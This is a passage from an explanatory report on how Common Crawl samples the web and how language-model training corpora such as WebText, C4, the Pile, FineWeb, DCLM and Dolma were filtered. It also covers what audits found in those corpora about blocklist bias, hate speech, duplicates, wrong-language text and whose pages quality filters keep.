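Blogspot leads partly because the list counts about 244,000 separate blogs, averaging 80 pages each, as one domain. Common Crawl also warns against reading the list as a ranking of importance. Its crawler obeys robots.txt and limits the load it puts on servers, so highly ranked domains "tend to be underrepresented".

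Common Crawl sets a higher page limit for well-linked domains, but the limit is rarely high enough to cover a site with tens of millions of pages. Wikipedia has more than 60 million articles across its languages, and this crawl has 4.3 million of its pages. A well-linked museum with 500 pages may have nearly all of them crawled. The ranking therefore hurts unlinked sites most, and the page limits mostly affect very large sites. YouTube is an extreme case because the crawler saves the page around a video but not the video. Nagel recalled discussing with Elbaz whether crawling YouTube made sense. They dropped the question because the same reasoning would have excluded many other sites.

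Common Crawl runs a language detector on HTML pages and counts each page under the language the detector lists first. English accounts for roughly half of the archive, far more than any other language. Keenable's *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%*, an automatically generated compilation of Common Crawl's figures for August 2026, lists 122 languages below 0.1 percent, a few of them extinct or invented. Gujarati, the first language of about 65 million people, accounts for 0.0127 percent of the pages. That is around 270,000 pages, less than half of what the stock-image site Freepik had in December. Amharic, with about 35 million native speakers, accounts for 0.0046 percent. The detector can identify only 160 languages, so pages in any of the thousands of others get a wrong label or none.

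Some of Common Crawl's pages are in English because its crawler runs on servers in the United States, and sites with several language versions tend to send visitors from there the English one. OBDILCI, a group that studies languages online, tried to correct for multilingual sites when it sampled the million most visited websites. Its *MECILDI V1 FIRST RUN ON TRANCO SERIES* (2026) reports that 22 percent of the pages on those websites were in English. The method is new and the sites differ from Common Crawl's, so the gap between that figure and Common Crawl's English share is only a rough guide to how far the archive overstates English. The archive is broader geographically than its languages suggest. Addresses under national domains such as .de and .jp made up 42 percent of the March 2025 crawl.

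### A sample with a permanent core

The crawl engineer told Baack that the archive's share of the web was "very, very small", and the people who make the archive are exasperated when journalists and developers describe it as a copy of the internet. In *CC as % of the web?*, Allison (2025) asked the Edinburgh computer scientist Henry Thompson for a percentage, and he answered "0%, to quite a few decimal places". Nobody can calculate a real figure, because servers generate many pages on request, from the date, the visitor's location or a search term, so the number of possible pages has no limit.

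A small sample can still be a fair one if every page has a similar chance of selection. In *Measuring What the Crawler Sees*, Paris, Celikkanat and Foppiano (2026), three engineers at Common Crawl, tested whether domains had equal chances of appearing in its crawls from 2020 to 2025. They began with a model in which each crawl draws at random from a changing population. The model has two unknowns, the share of domains that survive from one crawl to the next and the share of existing domains that each crawl captures. They estimated both from the overlap between pairs of crawls, and again from the number of different domains found over a run of crawls. The two estimates would have agreed if the chances were equal, but they differed. A model with two groups of domains fitted better. It has a persistent core that every crawl captures and a shell of domains that appear in some crawls but not others.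 Some disagreement remained, which suggests that chances also vary within the shell.

The engineers say the core consists of well-linked addresses, which almost any sensible crawler would keep visiting. A corpus builder who adds more crawls therefore gets new sites from the shell but also gets the core again. In 2023 the crawl engineer estimated that about half of each month's addresses had appeared before. In August 2026 about a third of the pages, 0.7 billion of 2.14 billion, were new to the archive. Deduplication removes identical copies, but a core page that changes every month can remain in many versions.

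The crawler returns less and less often to pages that never change, so an old, stable page may be missing from the latest crawl but present in one from three years earlier. Developers who train on only one recent crawl will therefore miss some settled reference material that the archive holds.

Researchers still use the archive to study the web because nothing else open to them is as large or as well indexed. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* calls it the best available stand-in for the crawlable web and notes that researchers can sample pages from a crawl with known probabilities. Those probabilities apply only to pages already in the crawl, and the chance that a given page on the web got into it is unknown.

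### Why Common Crawl leaves harmful pages in

Common Crawl keeps pages containing hate speech partly for researchers who study it. The director also told Baack that rules should not forbid machines to read pages that people may read, and that anyone who wants to change a model's behaviour should do it "at the point of use". This is a strong argument for a research archive, because users can filter a complete collection themselves but cannot restore pages that the archivist discarded.

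Leaving the filtering to developers works less well for language models, because every developer then has to filter with care. Baack found that many had not. Some used crude automatic rules aimed mainly at pornography, and others never disclosed what they had removed. He accepts that Common Crawl and the developers share the responsibility. He proposes that independent organisations specialise in filtering the archive and keep their filters up to date, since developers usually lose interest in a filter once the model is finished.

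Editorial judgement also shapes the crawl. Staff step in by hand when the crawler gets caught in networks of spam sites, which the director described as "junk pages trying to sell you blenders and stuff". The quota and the ranking also exclude pages, using links as the measure of quality. The crawl can therefore include an abusive post on a well-linked forum but will probably leave out a careful local history on a site that nobody links to. Baack suggests that volunteers could help choose what to crawl, which would bring in more pages from communities that the link ranking misses.

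Common Crawl has since moved some way in that direction. Rich Skrenta, who created blekko and has run Common Crawl since 2023, lists among its values in *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) that the dataset should represent the open web's languages, communities and cultures. Since October 2024 the organisation has invited speakers of other languages to suggest sites. Thom Vaughan, one of its engineers, reported an early count of more than 4,700 addresses from 67 people. Each address can lead the crawler to many more pages, but the suggestions join a database of billions, and how often the crawler returns still depends on the link ranking.

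Common Crawl has not changed its policy on harmful or worthless text. In 2025 it began publishing quality and subject labels, produced with IBM's GneissWeb tools, so that users can pick out medical or educational pages, for example. The labels are optional, and pages that score badly stay in the archive.

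## The first web-scale training corpora and their successors, 2018 to 2026

Common Crawl leaves filtering to its users, and between 2018 and 2021 a few teams developed filtering methods that most others copied. They could not pay people to read billions of pages, so they relied on free signs of quality: votes on Reddit, resemblance to Wikipedia, and short lists of cleaning rules. Later teams have replaced some of these signs but still sort pages in much the same way.

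### Reddit votes and cleaning rules

OpenAI built the WebText corpus to train GPT-2, released in 2019. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, by Radford, Wu and colleagues, reports that the team first tried Common Crawl and found, as others had, that much of its text was unintelligible. Earlier researchers had kept only the documents most similar to their target test. OpenAI rejected that method because it wanted a model that could attempt tasks nobody had chosen in advance, and paying people to sort a whole crawl would have cost too much. The team instead collected pages linked from posts on Reddit, a large discussion site, that had at least three karma, a score based on users' votes.

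There were 45 million such links. The version used to train GPT-2 included links only up to December 2017. After the team removed duplicates and cleaned the text, it held slightly over eight million documents, totaling 40 gigabytes. The team left out Wikipedia because many test sets draw on it, and the overlap would have made the results hard to interpret.

Radford and colleagues built WebText from links that had received at least three karma on Reddit. They took this low threshold as a hint that other users had found a link "interesting, educational, or just funny"; it did not measure accuracy. Its main advantage was that it was cheap. *WebText Background*, part of the documentation for OpenWebText2, an open imitation of WebText, notes that Reddit offers "decentralized curation by design", whereas sorting Common Crawl by hand is expensive.

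Google's researchers started from Common Crawl and cleaned it. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019) sets out how they made the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, or C4, from the plain-text files of the April 2019 crawl. They applied these rules:

- Keep a line only if it has at least three words and ends in a full stop, exclamation mark, question mark or closing quotation mark.
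- Delete any line containing the word "Javascript", which usually comes from a browser warning.
- Delete any page with fewer than five sentences, with the placeholder text "lorem ipsum", or with a curly bracket, which is common in computer code and rare in prose.
- Delete any page containing a word from a public blocklist, the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene or Otherwise Bad Words".
- Where the same three sentences in a row occur more than once, keep one copy.
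- Keep a page only if a language detector is at least 99 percent sure that it is in English.

A monthly crawl then held about 20 terabytes of text, and C4 came to about 750 gigabytes. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) applied several of C4's rules one at a time to a cleaned version of the same crawl. The punctuation rule alone removed about 30 percent of the tokens, and the bracket rule removed 2.8 percent. The blocklist rule deleted any page containing a listed word, whatever the page's subject, so it also removed harmless pages, including some by and for gay and transgender people. The bracket rule left very little code, so builders of later corpora had to get code from GitHub.

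### GPT-3's quality classifier

For GPT-3, OpenAI needed far more text than Reddit's links could supply. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, took 41 monthly crawls from 2016 to 2019, which came to 45 terabytes of compressed text, and used a classifier to pick out the pages that most resembled text they already trusted. Most later corpora use some version of the same method:

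1. The builders choose a reference text to serve as examples of good pages. OpenAI used WebText, Wikipedia and a collection of books from the web. For bad examples it used unfiltered Common Crawl.
2. They fit a simple statistical model to the words in both sets. Words that are more common in the reference text raise a page's score, and words that are more common in the raw crawl lower it.
3. The classifier gives every page in the crawl a score between 0 and 1, its estimate of how likely the page is to belong with the reference text.
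4. The builders keep the pages that score above a threshold.

OpenAI replaced the fixed threshold in the last step with a lottery. For each page the program drew a random number from a Pareto distribution, in which small numbers are common and large ones rare, and kept the page if the number was greater than 1 minus the score. With OpenAI's setting, a page with score s had this chance of staying in:

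P(keep) = 1 / (2 − s)⁹

Pages that scored 1 were always kept. The chance of keeping a page was 42 percent at a score of 0.9, under 3 percent at 0.5, and 1 in 512 at zero. The team wanted mostly high-scoring pages, with a few unlike the reference texts, and chose the exponent 9 to match the distribution of the classifier's scores on WebText. After filtering, 570 gigabytes remained.

A classifier of this kind measures vocabulary and cannot check facts or follow an argument, so "quality" came to mean using the same words as Wikipedia and the websites popular on Reddit. OpenAI had good practical reasons for choosing these references. It already had WebText, and anyone can download the whole text of Wikipedia for free. Brown and colleagues found that the filtering lowered the model's loss on several other kinds of text, which is evidence that it was better than no filter, but they report no comparison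 with other references.

Reddit users' votes influenced GPT-3's training data in two ways, because OpenAI trained the model on an enlarged WebText and also used WebText to select pages from Common Crawl. Baack objects to this use of Reddit votes, arguing that the site's users are much alike and that some belong to toxic communities whose favourite links also count. He also cites research showing that a classifier applied too strictly selects pages that only superficially resemble the reference text.

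### The GPT-3 mixture

OpenAI added four smaller sources to the filtered crawl and decided how often the model would see each one.

| Source | Stored tokens | Share of stored tokens | Share of training tokens | Passes over the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, filtered | 410 billion | 82% | 60% | 0.44 |
| WebText2 (enlarged WebText) | 19 billion | 4% | 22% | 2.9 |
| Books1 | 12 billion | 2% | 8% | 1.9 |
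| Books2 | 55 billion | 11% | 8% | 0.43 |
| Wikipedia in English | 3 billion | 0.6% | 3% | 3.4 |

OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, of which 60 percent, or 180 billion, came from Common Crawl. Training used less than half of the filtered crawl but went through Wikipedia more than three times. Baack's statement that over 80 percent of GPT-3's tokens came from Common Crawl is correct for the stored text but not for the tokens used in training.

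The published figures for GPT-3's training data are not quite consistent. WebText2's 22 percent share would be 66 billion tokens, or 3.5 passes over its 19 billion, rather than the published 2.9, and rounding cannot explain the gap. On either figure, a token from a page that Reddit users had linked to counted six to eight times as much as a token from the filtered crawl. Brown and colleagues say they sampled more often from datasets that "we view as higher-quality", and they accepted that this would cause a little overfitting, or learning repeated text too closely. GPT-3's developers chose these sampling weights by judgement, whereas Olmo 3's came from experiments.

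### The Pile

OpenAI published neither WebText nor GPT-3's corpus. EleutherAI, a collective of volunteer researchers, built a public alternative that drew much less on the general web. In *The Pile*, Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021) combined 22 sources into 825 gibibytes (about 886 gigabytes) of text, almost all of it English. They argued that a model learns more from many good and varied collections than from a handful, and gave filtered web crawl data only 18 percent of the training weight.

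About half of the Pile, by weight, came from collections that open access, open licences and US copyright law had made easy to obtain in bulk. The largest was PubMed Central, at 14.4 percent, which was supplied partly through the deposit rule of the National Institutes of Health. ArXiv made up 9 percent, GitHub 7.6 percent, US court opinions 6.1 percent, Stack Exchange 5.1 percent and the background sections of US patents 3.7 percent. Most of the rest was PubMed abstracts, Wikipedia and summaries of medical research grants. The Pile also included material that was not open, such as Books3, a copy of the books on the private file-sharing site Bibliotik, which made up another 12 percent.

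The collective filtered its Common Crawl portion by GPT-3's method, using OpenWebText2 as the reference. OpenWebText2 extends WebText's rule of three Reddit points to links posted up to April 2020. The team also tried the whole Pile as the reference but found that the resulting classifier was not sensitive enough. It used the same lottery as GPT-3 with an exponent of 3 instead of 9, which gave even a page with a score of zero a 1 in 8 chance of being kept. This setting kept 24 percent of the text, while an exponent of 9 would have kept 6 percent. Gao and colleagues explain that they chose 3 to get a corpus of the size they needed.

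The team also used votes to select material from other sources. It took code only from GitHub projects with more than 100 stars, which are users' bookmarks, and described this as following WebText's approach. It took at most three answers to each Stack Exchange question, and only answers with at least three upvotes.

The team excluded some text on moral grounds. The proceedings of the US Congress are free to copy, but the team left them out after finding a large quantity of extremely racist speech in the record, which goes back to 1800. It also dropped a collection of erotic stories it had already processed, partly because they contained racial stereotypes. It left out hundreds of gibibytes of fan fiction only because other text was easier to get.

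In the team's tests, a model trained on the Pile predicted text from all 22 sources better than models trained on raw Common Crawl or on CC-100, an earlier filtered version. This was expected, because only the Pile model had been trained on most of those sources. Its better results on separate tests are more persuasive.

### How the choices persisted

After 2020, developers could quickly download filtered web text from C4 or the Pile. Baack lists both among the few filtered versions of Common Crawl that developers reuse most. Meta included C4 in the training data for its first Llama model. RedPajama, an open imitation of Llama's corpus, kept Llama's proportions of about two-thirds Common Crawl and one-third Wikipedia, books, code, papers and Stack Exchange. RedPajama's builders trained a classifier to filter its crawl, again using Wikipedia as the standard.

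BigScience, a year-long workshop that began in May 2021 and drew more than a thousand participants, set out to train a multilingual model on text that people had chosen with care. It still relied partly on the kinds of sources earlier corpora had used. *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (Laurençon, Saulnier and colleagues, 2023) describes the resulting 1.6 terabytes of text in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages, which the workshop used to train a model called BLOOM. Volunteers, many from local research communities, catalogued 252 sources and proposed further websites to broaden the geographical coverage. Sources that people had selected supplied 62 percent of the corpus.

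The other 38 percent came from OSCAR, a version of Common Crawl's February 2021 crawl sorted by language. Laurençon and colleagues say they included it partly because earlier models had relied so heavily on Common Crawl that leaving it out would be "too much of a departure and risk invalidating comparisons". They were also about a third short of the text they needed to make good use of their computing budget. Heavy reliance on one source puts anyone who tries a new kind of corpus at a disadvantage, because the more models share that source, the harder it is to interpret the results of a model trained without it.

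BigScience depended on Common Crawl for much of the hand-picked text as well. It looked for the 614 websites on its list in 18 of Common Crawl's releases from 2020 and 2021 instead of crawling them itself. It found nothing from 48 of the sites and no ordinary web pages from another 27, so about one in eight was missing or unusable.

The workshop changed how filtering worked by having native speakers review sample pages and set the thresholds for each of the 13 languages it took from OSCAR. They also wrote lists of flagged words to catch pornographic spam rather than sexual vocabulary in general. Their filters removed 5 percent of the Basque documents, 17 percent of the English and 49 percent of the Bengali, so a single threshold for every language would have suited few of them. English still made up 30 percent of the corpus, and African languages totaled 0.4 gigabytes.

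Old rules also survived because they did well in tests. Penedo and colleagues at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, built the FineWeb corpus from 96 Common Crawl releases. They trained more than 70 small models to compare ways of cleaning the text. Five years after its release, C4 still beat early versions of FineWeb on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending to a passage. The team therefore adopted most of C4's rules, including the one on curly brackets. They replaced its punctuation rule, which had removed 30 percent of the tokens, with a milder one that removed 10 percent by dropping pages where 12 percent or fewer of the lines ended in punctuation. They removed adult websites using a list of their addresses.

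In one experiment, they removed duplicates across all 96 releases, starting with the newest, so that an old release kept only text that did not appear in any later release. This removed up to 90 percent of the oldest releases. Contrary to what most builders would have expected, a model trained on the text left from a 2013 crawl did worse than one trained on the text removed from it. The remaining text had more advertisements and lists of keywords. Pages that last from crawl to crawl seem to be better on average than pages that appear once and vanish.

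Penedo and colleagues removed duplicates from FineWeb only within each Common Crawl release, so a page that stayed the same for ten crawls can appear ten times. This gives extra weight to the well-linked domains that Common Crawl captures every time, although nobody chose that weighting.

### New reference texts

GPT-3's choice of references went largely untested until 2024. In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) held everything about training constant except the data. They extracted 240 trillion tokens from all Common Crawl releases before 2023, filtered them in different ways, trained models of fixed sizes on the results and scored the models on standard tasks. On their main scale, 0 is random guessing and 100 is a perfect score.

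In one set of runs with models of about seven billion parameters, only the classifier's reference text varied. Each classifier kept the highest-scoring tenth of the pages.

| Reference text for the classifier | Average score on 22 tasks |
|---|---|
| Instructions with answers, plus popular explanations from Reddit | 41.0 |
| GPT-3's references (approximately) | 37.5 |
| Wikipedia | 35.7 |
| OpenWebText2 | 34.7 |

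The winning reference combined OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions and answers written mostly by AI models, with high-scoring posts from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Wikipedia and pages linked from Reddit had worked as references, but this combination worked better. It probably helps because the tasks are mostly questions, and the classifier favours pages that explain things and answer questions. The result is less certain than a gap of 3.5 points suggests, because Li and colleagues lacked the resources to repeat their runs often enough to measure how much scores vary by chance.

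They also tried choosing pages by PageRank, Google's link-based ranking, but keeping the top fifth lowered a smaller model's score from 27.5 to 26.1. This suggests that popularity among other websites is a poor guide to what helps a model. It does not show that Common Crawl's crawler chooses badly, because Common Crawl's own ranking uses a different formula and had already shaped the pool. People's ratings of pages also did little to predict which ones made good training data.

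The hand-picked sources that the Pile had relied on also lost some of their advantage. Adding Wikipedia, books, papers, code and Stack Exchange raised the score of a model trained on C4 by 2.2 points, but lowered the score of one trained on the new filtered crawl by 1.2. The finished corpus, DCLM-Baseline, holds 3.8 trillion of the original 240 trillion tokens. Models trained on it were weaker at mathematics and programming, and Li and colleagues added datasets for both when training their largest model.

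Penedo and colleagues selected pages using a language model's grades rather than a reference text. Meta's Llama 3 70B graded 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. Grading all of FineWeb this way would have cost far too much, so the team trained a small model to predict Llama's grades and ran it on all 15 trillion tokens. Pages that scored 3 or more became FineWeb-Edu, which has 1.3 trillion tokens, about a twelfth of the total. The prompt specified a focus on primary and middle school pupils, because Llama might otherwise have favoured highly technical pages such as research abstracts.

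Training on FineWeb-Edu raised small models' scores on exam-style tests, from 33 to 37 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering dozens of school and university subjects, and from 46 to 57 percent on ARC, a set of school science questions. The filter also raised the share of pages on education, history, culture and politics and cut the share on business, law, entertainment and travel. Models trained on FineWeb-Edu became better at predicting Wikipedia, academic papers and code, and worse at predicting Reddit, 4chan and general web pages. Filtering based on Llama's ratings of educational value had brought the corpus back towards Wikipedia, although no one had used Wikipedia as the reference.

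In both projects, a page counted as good if it raised scores on a set of English-language tests of knowledge and reasoning. This standard is easier to defend than a hunch that Reddit links lead to good pages, but it is narrow. Li and colleagues leave fairness, safety and languages other than English to future work. Penedo and colleagues acknowledge that they tested their models only on academic benchmarks and before any post-training.

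### Dolma, from 2024 to Dolma 3

Ai2, the nonprofit behind Olmo, adopted these methods one after another in its successive corpora. *OLMo* (2024) introduced the first version of Dolma, with about 2.2 trillion tokens from Common Crawl, which Ai2 cleaned with rules borrowed partly from C4. For OLMo 2, Ai2 replaced those web pages with DCLM-Baseline. According to *OLMo-Detect*, the rest of the OLMo 2 corpus was also largely reused from other collections. Ai2 took the arXiv papers from RedPajama and the code from StarCoder, a collection made for an earlier programming model.

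Ai2 filtered the web pages again for a shorter final stage of pretraining. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that the team used existing classifiers from DataComp-LM and FineWeb-Edu. Pages that had ranked in the top tenth on the DataComp-LM classifier had to meet a stricter threshold on it, and about a third failed.

Dolma 3, the 5.9-trillion-token corpus used to pretrain Olmo 3, has its own classifier, but the reference texts are similar to DataComp-LM's, with chatbot conversations added. Wikipedia has almost disappeared from the mixture. GPT-3's training repeated Wikipedia more than three times, for a total of nine or ten billion tokens. Olmo 3's main stage of pretraining used almost twenty times as many tokens as GPT-3's, but only about 2.4 billion of them came from Wikipedia and Wikibooks. Common Crawl's share of the training tokens rose from 60 percent in GPT-3 to 76 percent in Olmo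 3.

The text now used to define quality reads much more like an AI assistant's writing. After the main stage, Ettinger and colleagues train Olmo 3 on another 100 billion tokens that combine the best-rated pages with mathematics and programming problems, questions with answers, and examples of following instructions. The model is therefore trained on a good deal of assistant-like text before post-training begins, partly because the team added it deliberately and partly because the filter tends to select web pages that read that way.

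## What audits found in the corpora, 2021 to 2026

The teams that built these corpora published their cleaning rules and their models' test scores, but rarely described what the finished text contained. It ran to hundreds of millions of pages, far more than they could read. Since 2021, other researchers have audited the open corpora by counting sources, searching for particular kinds of text and reading samples. Many of the corpora and filters they studied are now out of date, but newer ones reuse some of the same rules.

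### C4 and its blocklist

Google released the code for C4 but not the text, and running the code cost thousands of dollars. Dodge, Sap and colleagues ran it for *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) and published the result in three versions: one with all of C4's filters, one without the word blocklist, and one with only a language filter. This let them study both the text that the filters removed and the text that remained.

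The largest source in C4 by number of tokens was patents.google.com, Google's patent search site. Wikipedia, large newspapers, open access journals and the document-sharing site Scribd were also in the top 25. More than a tenth of the patents came from offices that require a language other than English. Google's software translates such patents unless the applicant supplied an English version, so C4 contained machine-written English more than three years before ChatGPT was released. Some patents were scans of old paper documents, with misspelled and missing words.

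In a sample of 175,000 pages, just over half were on servers in the United States. India had 3.4 percent as many pages as the US, and Nigeria 0.03 percent, although both have tens of millions of English speakers. The imbalance among authors is probably smaller, because a server's location is a poor guide to where the author lives. A business in Lagos, for example, may rent a server in Virginia.

The blocklist removed 30 million pages, which made up 8 percent of the pages but 21 percent of the tokens. The token share was higher because longer pages have more chances to contain a listed word. The removed pages averaged about 1,400 tokens, while the remaining pages averaged about 430.

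Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of those pages into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Sixteen clusters, with 31 percent of the pages, were largely sexual. Others covered medicine, science, law and politics. Pages that mentioned a sexual orientation were more likely to be removed than pages that mentioned a race or ethnicity. The researchers read a small sample of the removed pages and judged 22 percent of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36 percent of those mentioning "gay" to be neither offensive nor sexual. Several discussed same-sex marriage or dating.

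*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) estimated the dialect of each page considered for C4, a filtered web corpus, using a statistical model built from 60 million tweets and census data for the places the tweets came from. C4's word blocklist removed 42 percent of the pages in African American English and 32 percent of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6 percent of those in White-aligned English. African American English made up 0.07 percent of the pages in the finished corpus.

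The blocklist caused just part of that shortage, since restoring the removed pages would raise the share only to about 0.11 percent. The rest must have come from the web itself, the crawler or C4's other rules, unless a model built on tweets fails to recognise the dialect in longer and more formal pages.

Dodge and colleagues advise against word blocklists. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues checked page addresses for banned words and parts of words. This keeps a medical page that uses a banned word only in its text, but matching parts of words means that a list including "sex" would drop any site with "Essex" in its address.

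### Hate speech, duplicates and test questions

Common Crawl's archive, the source of C4, has no filter for abuse. In *What's in the Box?*, Luccioni and Viviano (2021) took a random 1 percent of the files in the late 2020 crawl and had 5.8 million pages after filtering by language. Three hate speech detectors flagged between 4 and 6.4 percent of the pages. A term search found that 1.4 percent of the pages contained at least three sexual terms.

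Luccioni and Viviano then tested a popular filter that uses perplexity, a measure of how badly a model trained on a reference text predicts a page (the exponential of the model's average loss). A page that reads like Wikipedia has low perplexity for a model trained on Wikipedia. They divided their pages into three equal groups by this score.

| Pages flagged for | Most like Wikipedia | Least like Wikipedia |
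|---|---|---|
| Ten or more sexual terms | 0.08% | 1.98% |
| Three or more hateful terms | 6.19% | 8.26% |
| Hate speech, by the detector HateSonar | 3.47% | 5.09% |
| Hate speech, by the detector DELIMIT | 5.77% | 5.66% |

The filter would have removed most of the pornography and left most of the hate speech, presumably because a racist essay can be as fluent as an encyclopedia article. The rates are rough because the detectors were trained on social media posts, and each found clear cases that the others missed. HateSonar also flagged debates about racial supremacy, which may include arguments against it.

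In *What's In My Big Data?* (2023), Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues built tools for counting and searching text and applied them to ten corpora, which, unusually, made the figures comparable. An automatic classifier marked between 1 and 16.5 percent of documents as toxic, depending on the corpus. The English part of mC4, the multilingual version of C4, contained an estimated 200 million email addresses. The corpora also differed in how heavily they relied on a single source. The New York Times supplied more pages to C4 than any other site, but less than 0.05 percent of the total, while the preprint server arXiv made up more than 12 percent of RedPajama.

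About half of RedPajama's documents and more than 60 percent of the Pile's were exact duplicates, in the Pile's case mostly because its builders had deliberately repeated some sources. In OSCAR, one notice telling visitors to register before logging in appeared 1.8 million times. The frequent duplicates also included automatic replies that websites send to crawlers they block, so some corpora contain these replies instead of the pages' actual content.

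Elazar and colleagues also searched four of the corpora for the questions, but not the answers, from 82 tests. A model trained on a test's questions may have an unfair advantage on that test. Most of the tests were absent, but RedPajama contained more than half of the questions from eight of them and every question from one. Ai2 used this audit while building the first Dolma and found a bug in its software for removing duplicates.

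### Text in the wrong language

English speakers could check C4 by reading it, but a typical corpus team has no one who can read a language such as Shona. For *Quality at a Glance*, Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues (2021) recruited 51 volunteers who together knew about 70 languages. The volunteers examined up to 100 random lines from each of 205 language collections in five public datasets, concentrating on the smallest collections. Where no speaker was available, they used dictionaries and web searches. Fifteen collections contained no correct sentences, and in 87, fewer than half of the lines were usable.

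Sixty-seven of those 87 belonged to datasets of paired sentences for training translation software, where a line also failed if the translation was wrong. The other 20 were among the 99 collections from OSCAR and mC4, which hold ordinary text for training language models. Those two corpora were in better condition, but mC4 had serious errors. Much of its Shona was Kinyarwanda, and much of its Hawaiian was Twi, a language of Ghana. The language detector had no label for Kinyarwanda or Twi.

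Builders had missed the problem partly because they judged their corpora as a whole. In mC4, 93 percent of sentences were correct when languages were weighted by size, but only 72 percent when they were weighted equally. Kreutzer and colleagues tried a better detector on CCAligned, a dataset of paired sentences, in the languages where fewer than half of the lines were correct. It raised the typical share of correct text from 14 to 44 percent but discarded more than three-quarters of the correct sentences.

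Correctly labelled text can still cover few subjects. *GlotCC* (2024), a Common Crawl corpus for minority languages, marks religious websites because almost all web text in some of these languages is religious. A model that learned a language from such pages would have little training text in that language on everyday subjects such as bus timetables.

### Whose pages the quality filters keep

A filter can also favour some writers of the same language over others. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) tested this for GPT-3's filter using American high school newspapers, because they could estimate the writers' circumstances. They collected 910,000 articles from 1,410 schools and matched the schools to official data on pupils, house prices, education and rural population. They then rebuilt the filter from OpenAI's description and scored every article.

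Schools in richer, more urban and better-educated areas scored higher, as did larger schools. Each effect was modest, but together they were larger. A doubling of local house prices, with the other factors held constant, raised a school's average score by one percentage point. The study's equation predicts an average score of about 0.36 for a public school with 2,000 pupils in a wholly urban county where homes cost $800,000 and 60 percent of adults have degrees. It predicts about 0.22 for a public school with 250 pupils in a wholly rural county where homes cost $100,000 and 20 percent of adults have degrees. Under GPT-3's random filtering, a page scoring 0.36 had a 1.2 percent chance of staying in the corpus, and a page scoring 0.22 had a 0.6 percent chance.

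But the school and its surroundings explained only 14 percent of the variation between newspapers, and subject matter had larger effects. Among opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered an article's score by 5 points, so students who write about their own lives are at a disadvantage wherever they live.

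Gururangan and colleagues also checked whether the scores matched other ideas of quality. Articles from reliable and unreliable news outlets received similar scores, and prize-winning poetry and plays scored below amateur fan fiction. The news result is more worrying for a model's accuracy, because it means the filter gave no protection against well-written falsehoods.

In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) examined whether filters treat groups of website owners differently across the wider web. They found 10.3 million websites with an "about" page in Common Crawl and used software to extract the owner's interests, occupation and location. They then ran ten filters on one other page chosen at random from each site. In one test, they removed the lowest-scoring tenth of all pages, so a group that a filter treated like everyone else would lose 10 percent of its pages.

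Lucy and colleagues found that a classifier trained on pages linked from Reddit removed 31 percent of home inspectors' pages and about a quarter of estate agents'. When they instead kept only the top-scoring tenth of pages, the same classifier kept 43 percent of game developers' pages. A classifier trained on Wikipedia most favoured pages by prizewinners, sopranos and conductors. Each classifier had learned the subjects of its reference text as well as its style. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, pages by individuals were kept more often than pages by organisations, many of which were shops that listed products.

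Language filters removed pages from some regions more often than others. One was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe, even though another detector had already classed every page in the sample as probably English. Nearly 30 percent of the Eastern Asian sites were about industrial products and equipment, a subject that scored badly everywhere, but Asian pages still scored lowest after the researchers controlled for subject. Many of these pages contained a translation alongside the English, and some filters misclassified local names as foreign text.

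The evidence on wealth is mixed. Lucy and colleagues found that pages by people in less prestigious occupations scored slightly lower, but found no significant link with a country's income. They tested each filter alone, whereas developers apply several in a row, and the losses may add up or overlap. All ten filters predate the classifiers behind DataComp-LM, FineWeb-Edu and Olmo 3, which score explanations and answers highly. These newer classifiers probably favor and exclude different pages, since their reference texts cover different subjects.

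Developers accept such losses because filtering improves test scores. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) compared filtered versions of a web corpus with the unfiltered pool and reports that large enough models, given enough training, eventually did better when trained on the unfiltered pool. A model with 15 million parameters showed no sign of doing so. If the result holds at commercial scale, developers could keep many more kinds of writing without making their models less capable, though they would also keep hate speech.

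### From a corpus to a model's behaviour

An audit counts what is in a corpus, but a model may not learn from that text in proportion to the count. Developers repeat some sources and use only part of others, as they did with GPT-3, and post-training further changes the model's behaviour. A model will probably handle a dialect or region worse if its corpus contains little text from it, because errors on rare text add little to the total loss. Dodge and colleagues predict this for people whose pages the blocklist removed, but they did not test the prediction by training a model with those pages restored.

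"Documenting Large Webtext Corpora" (2021) came closest to linking text to model behaviour in a test of ethnic bias. The test put 294,000 questions to UnifiedQA, a question-answering model adapted from one that Google had trained on C4. Each question described two people of different ethnicities and asked, for instance, which was a bad driver, without giving any evidence either way. The model tended to choose "Jewish" people for the flattering answers and "Arab" people for the unflattering ones. In C4, 73.2 percent of the emotionally loaded words near "Jewish" were positive, compared with 65.7 percent near "Arab".

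C4 and the model are biased in the same direction, but the model's later training could also have produced its bias, and a comparison of two ethnicities is weak evidence for a general rule. The gap between the two groups was smaller in C4's articles from The New York Times and absent from those of Al Jazeera, the Qatari broadcaster. A different mixture of news sources might therefore have produced a less biased model, but confirming this would require training one.

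Kreutzer and colleagues examined how a translation model trained on two of the faulty datasets and similar text performed across 21 languages. Its performance had a correlation of 0.44 with the share of correct sentences, 0.66 with the amount of text, and 0.73 with the estimated number of good sentences, where 1 is a perfect correlation. This pattern is consistent with bad text harming a model, but languages with more good text also differ in other ways, such as their similarity to English.

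### Audits of licences

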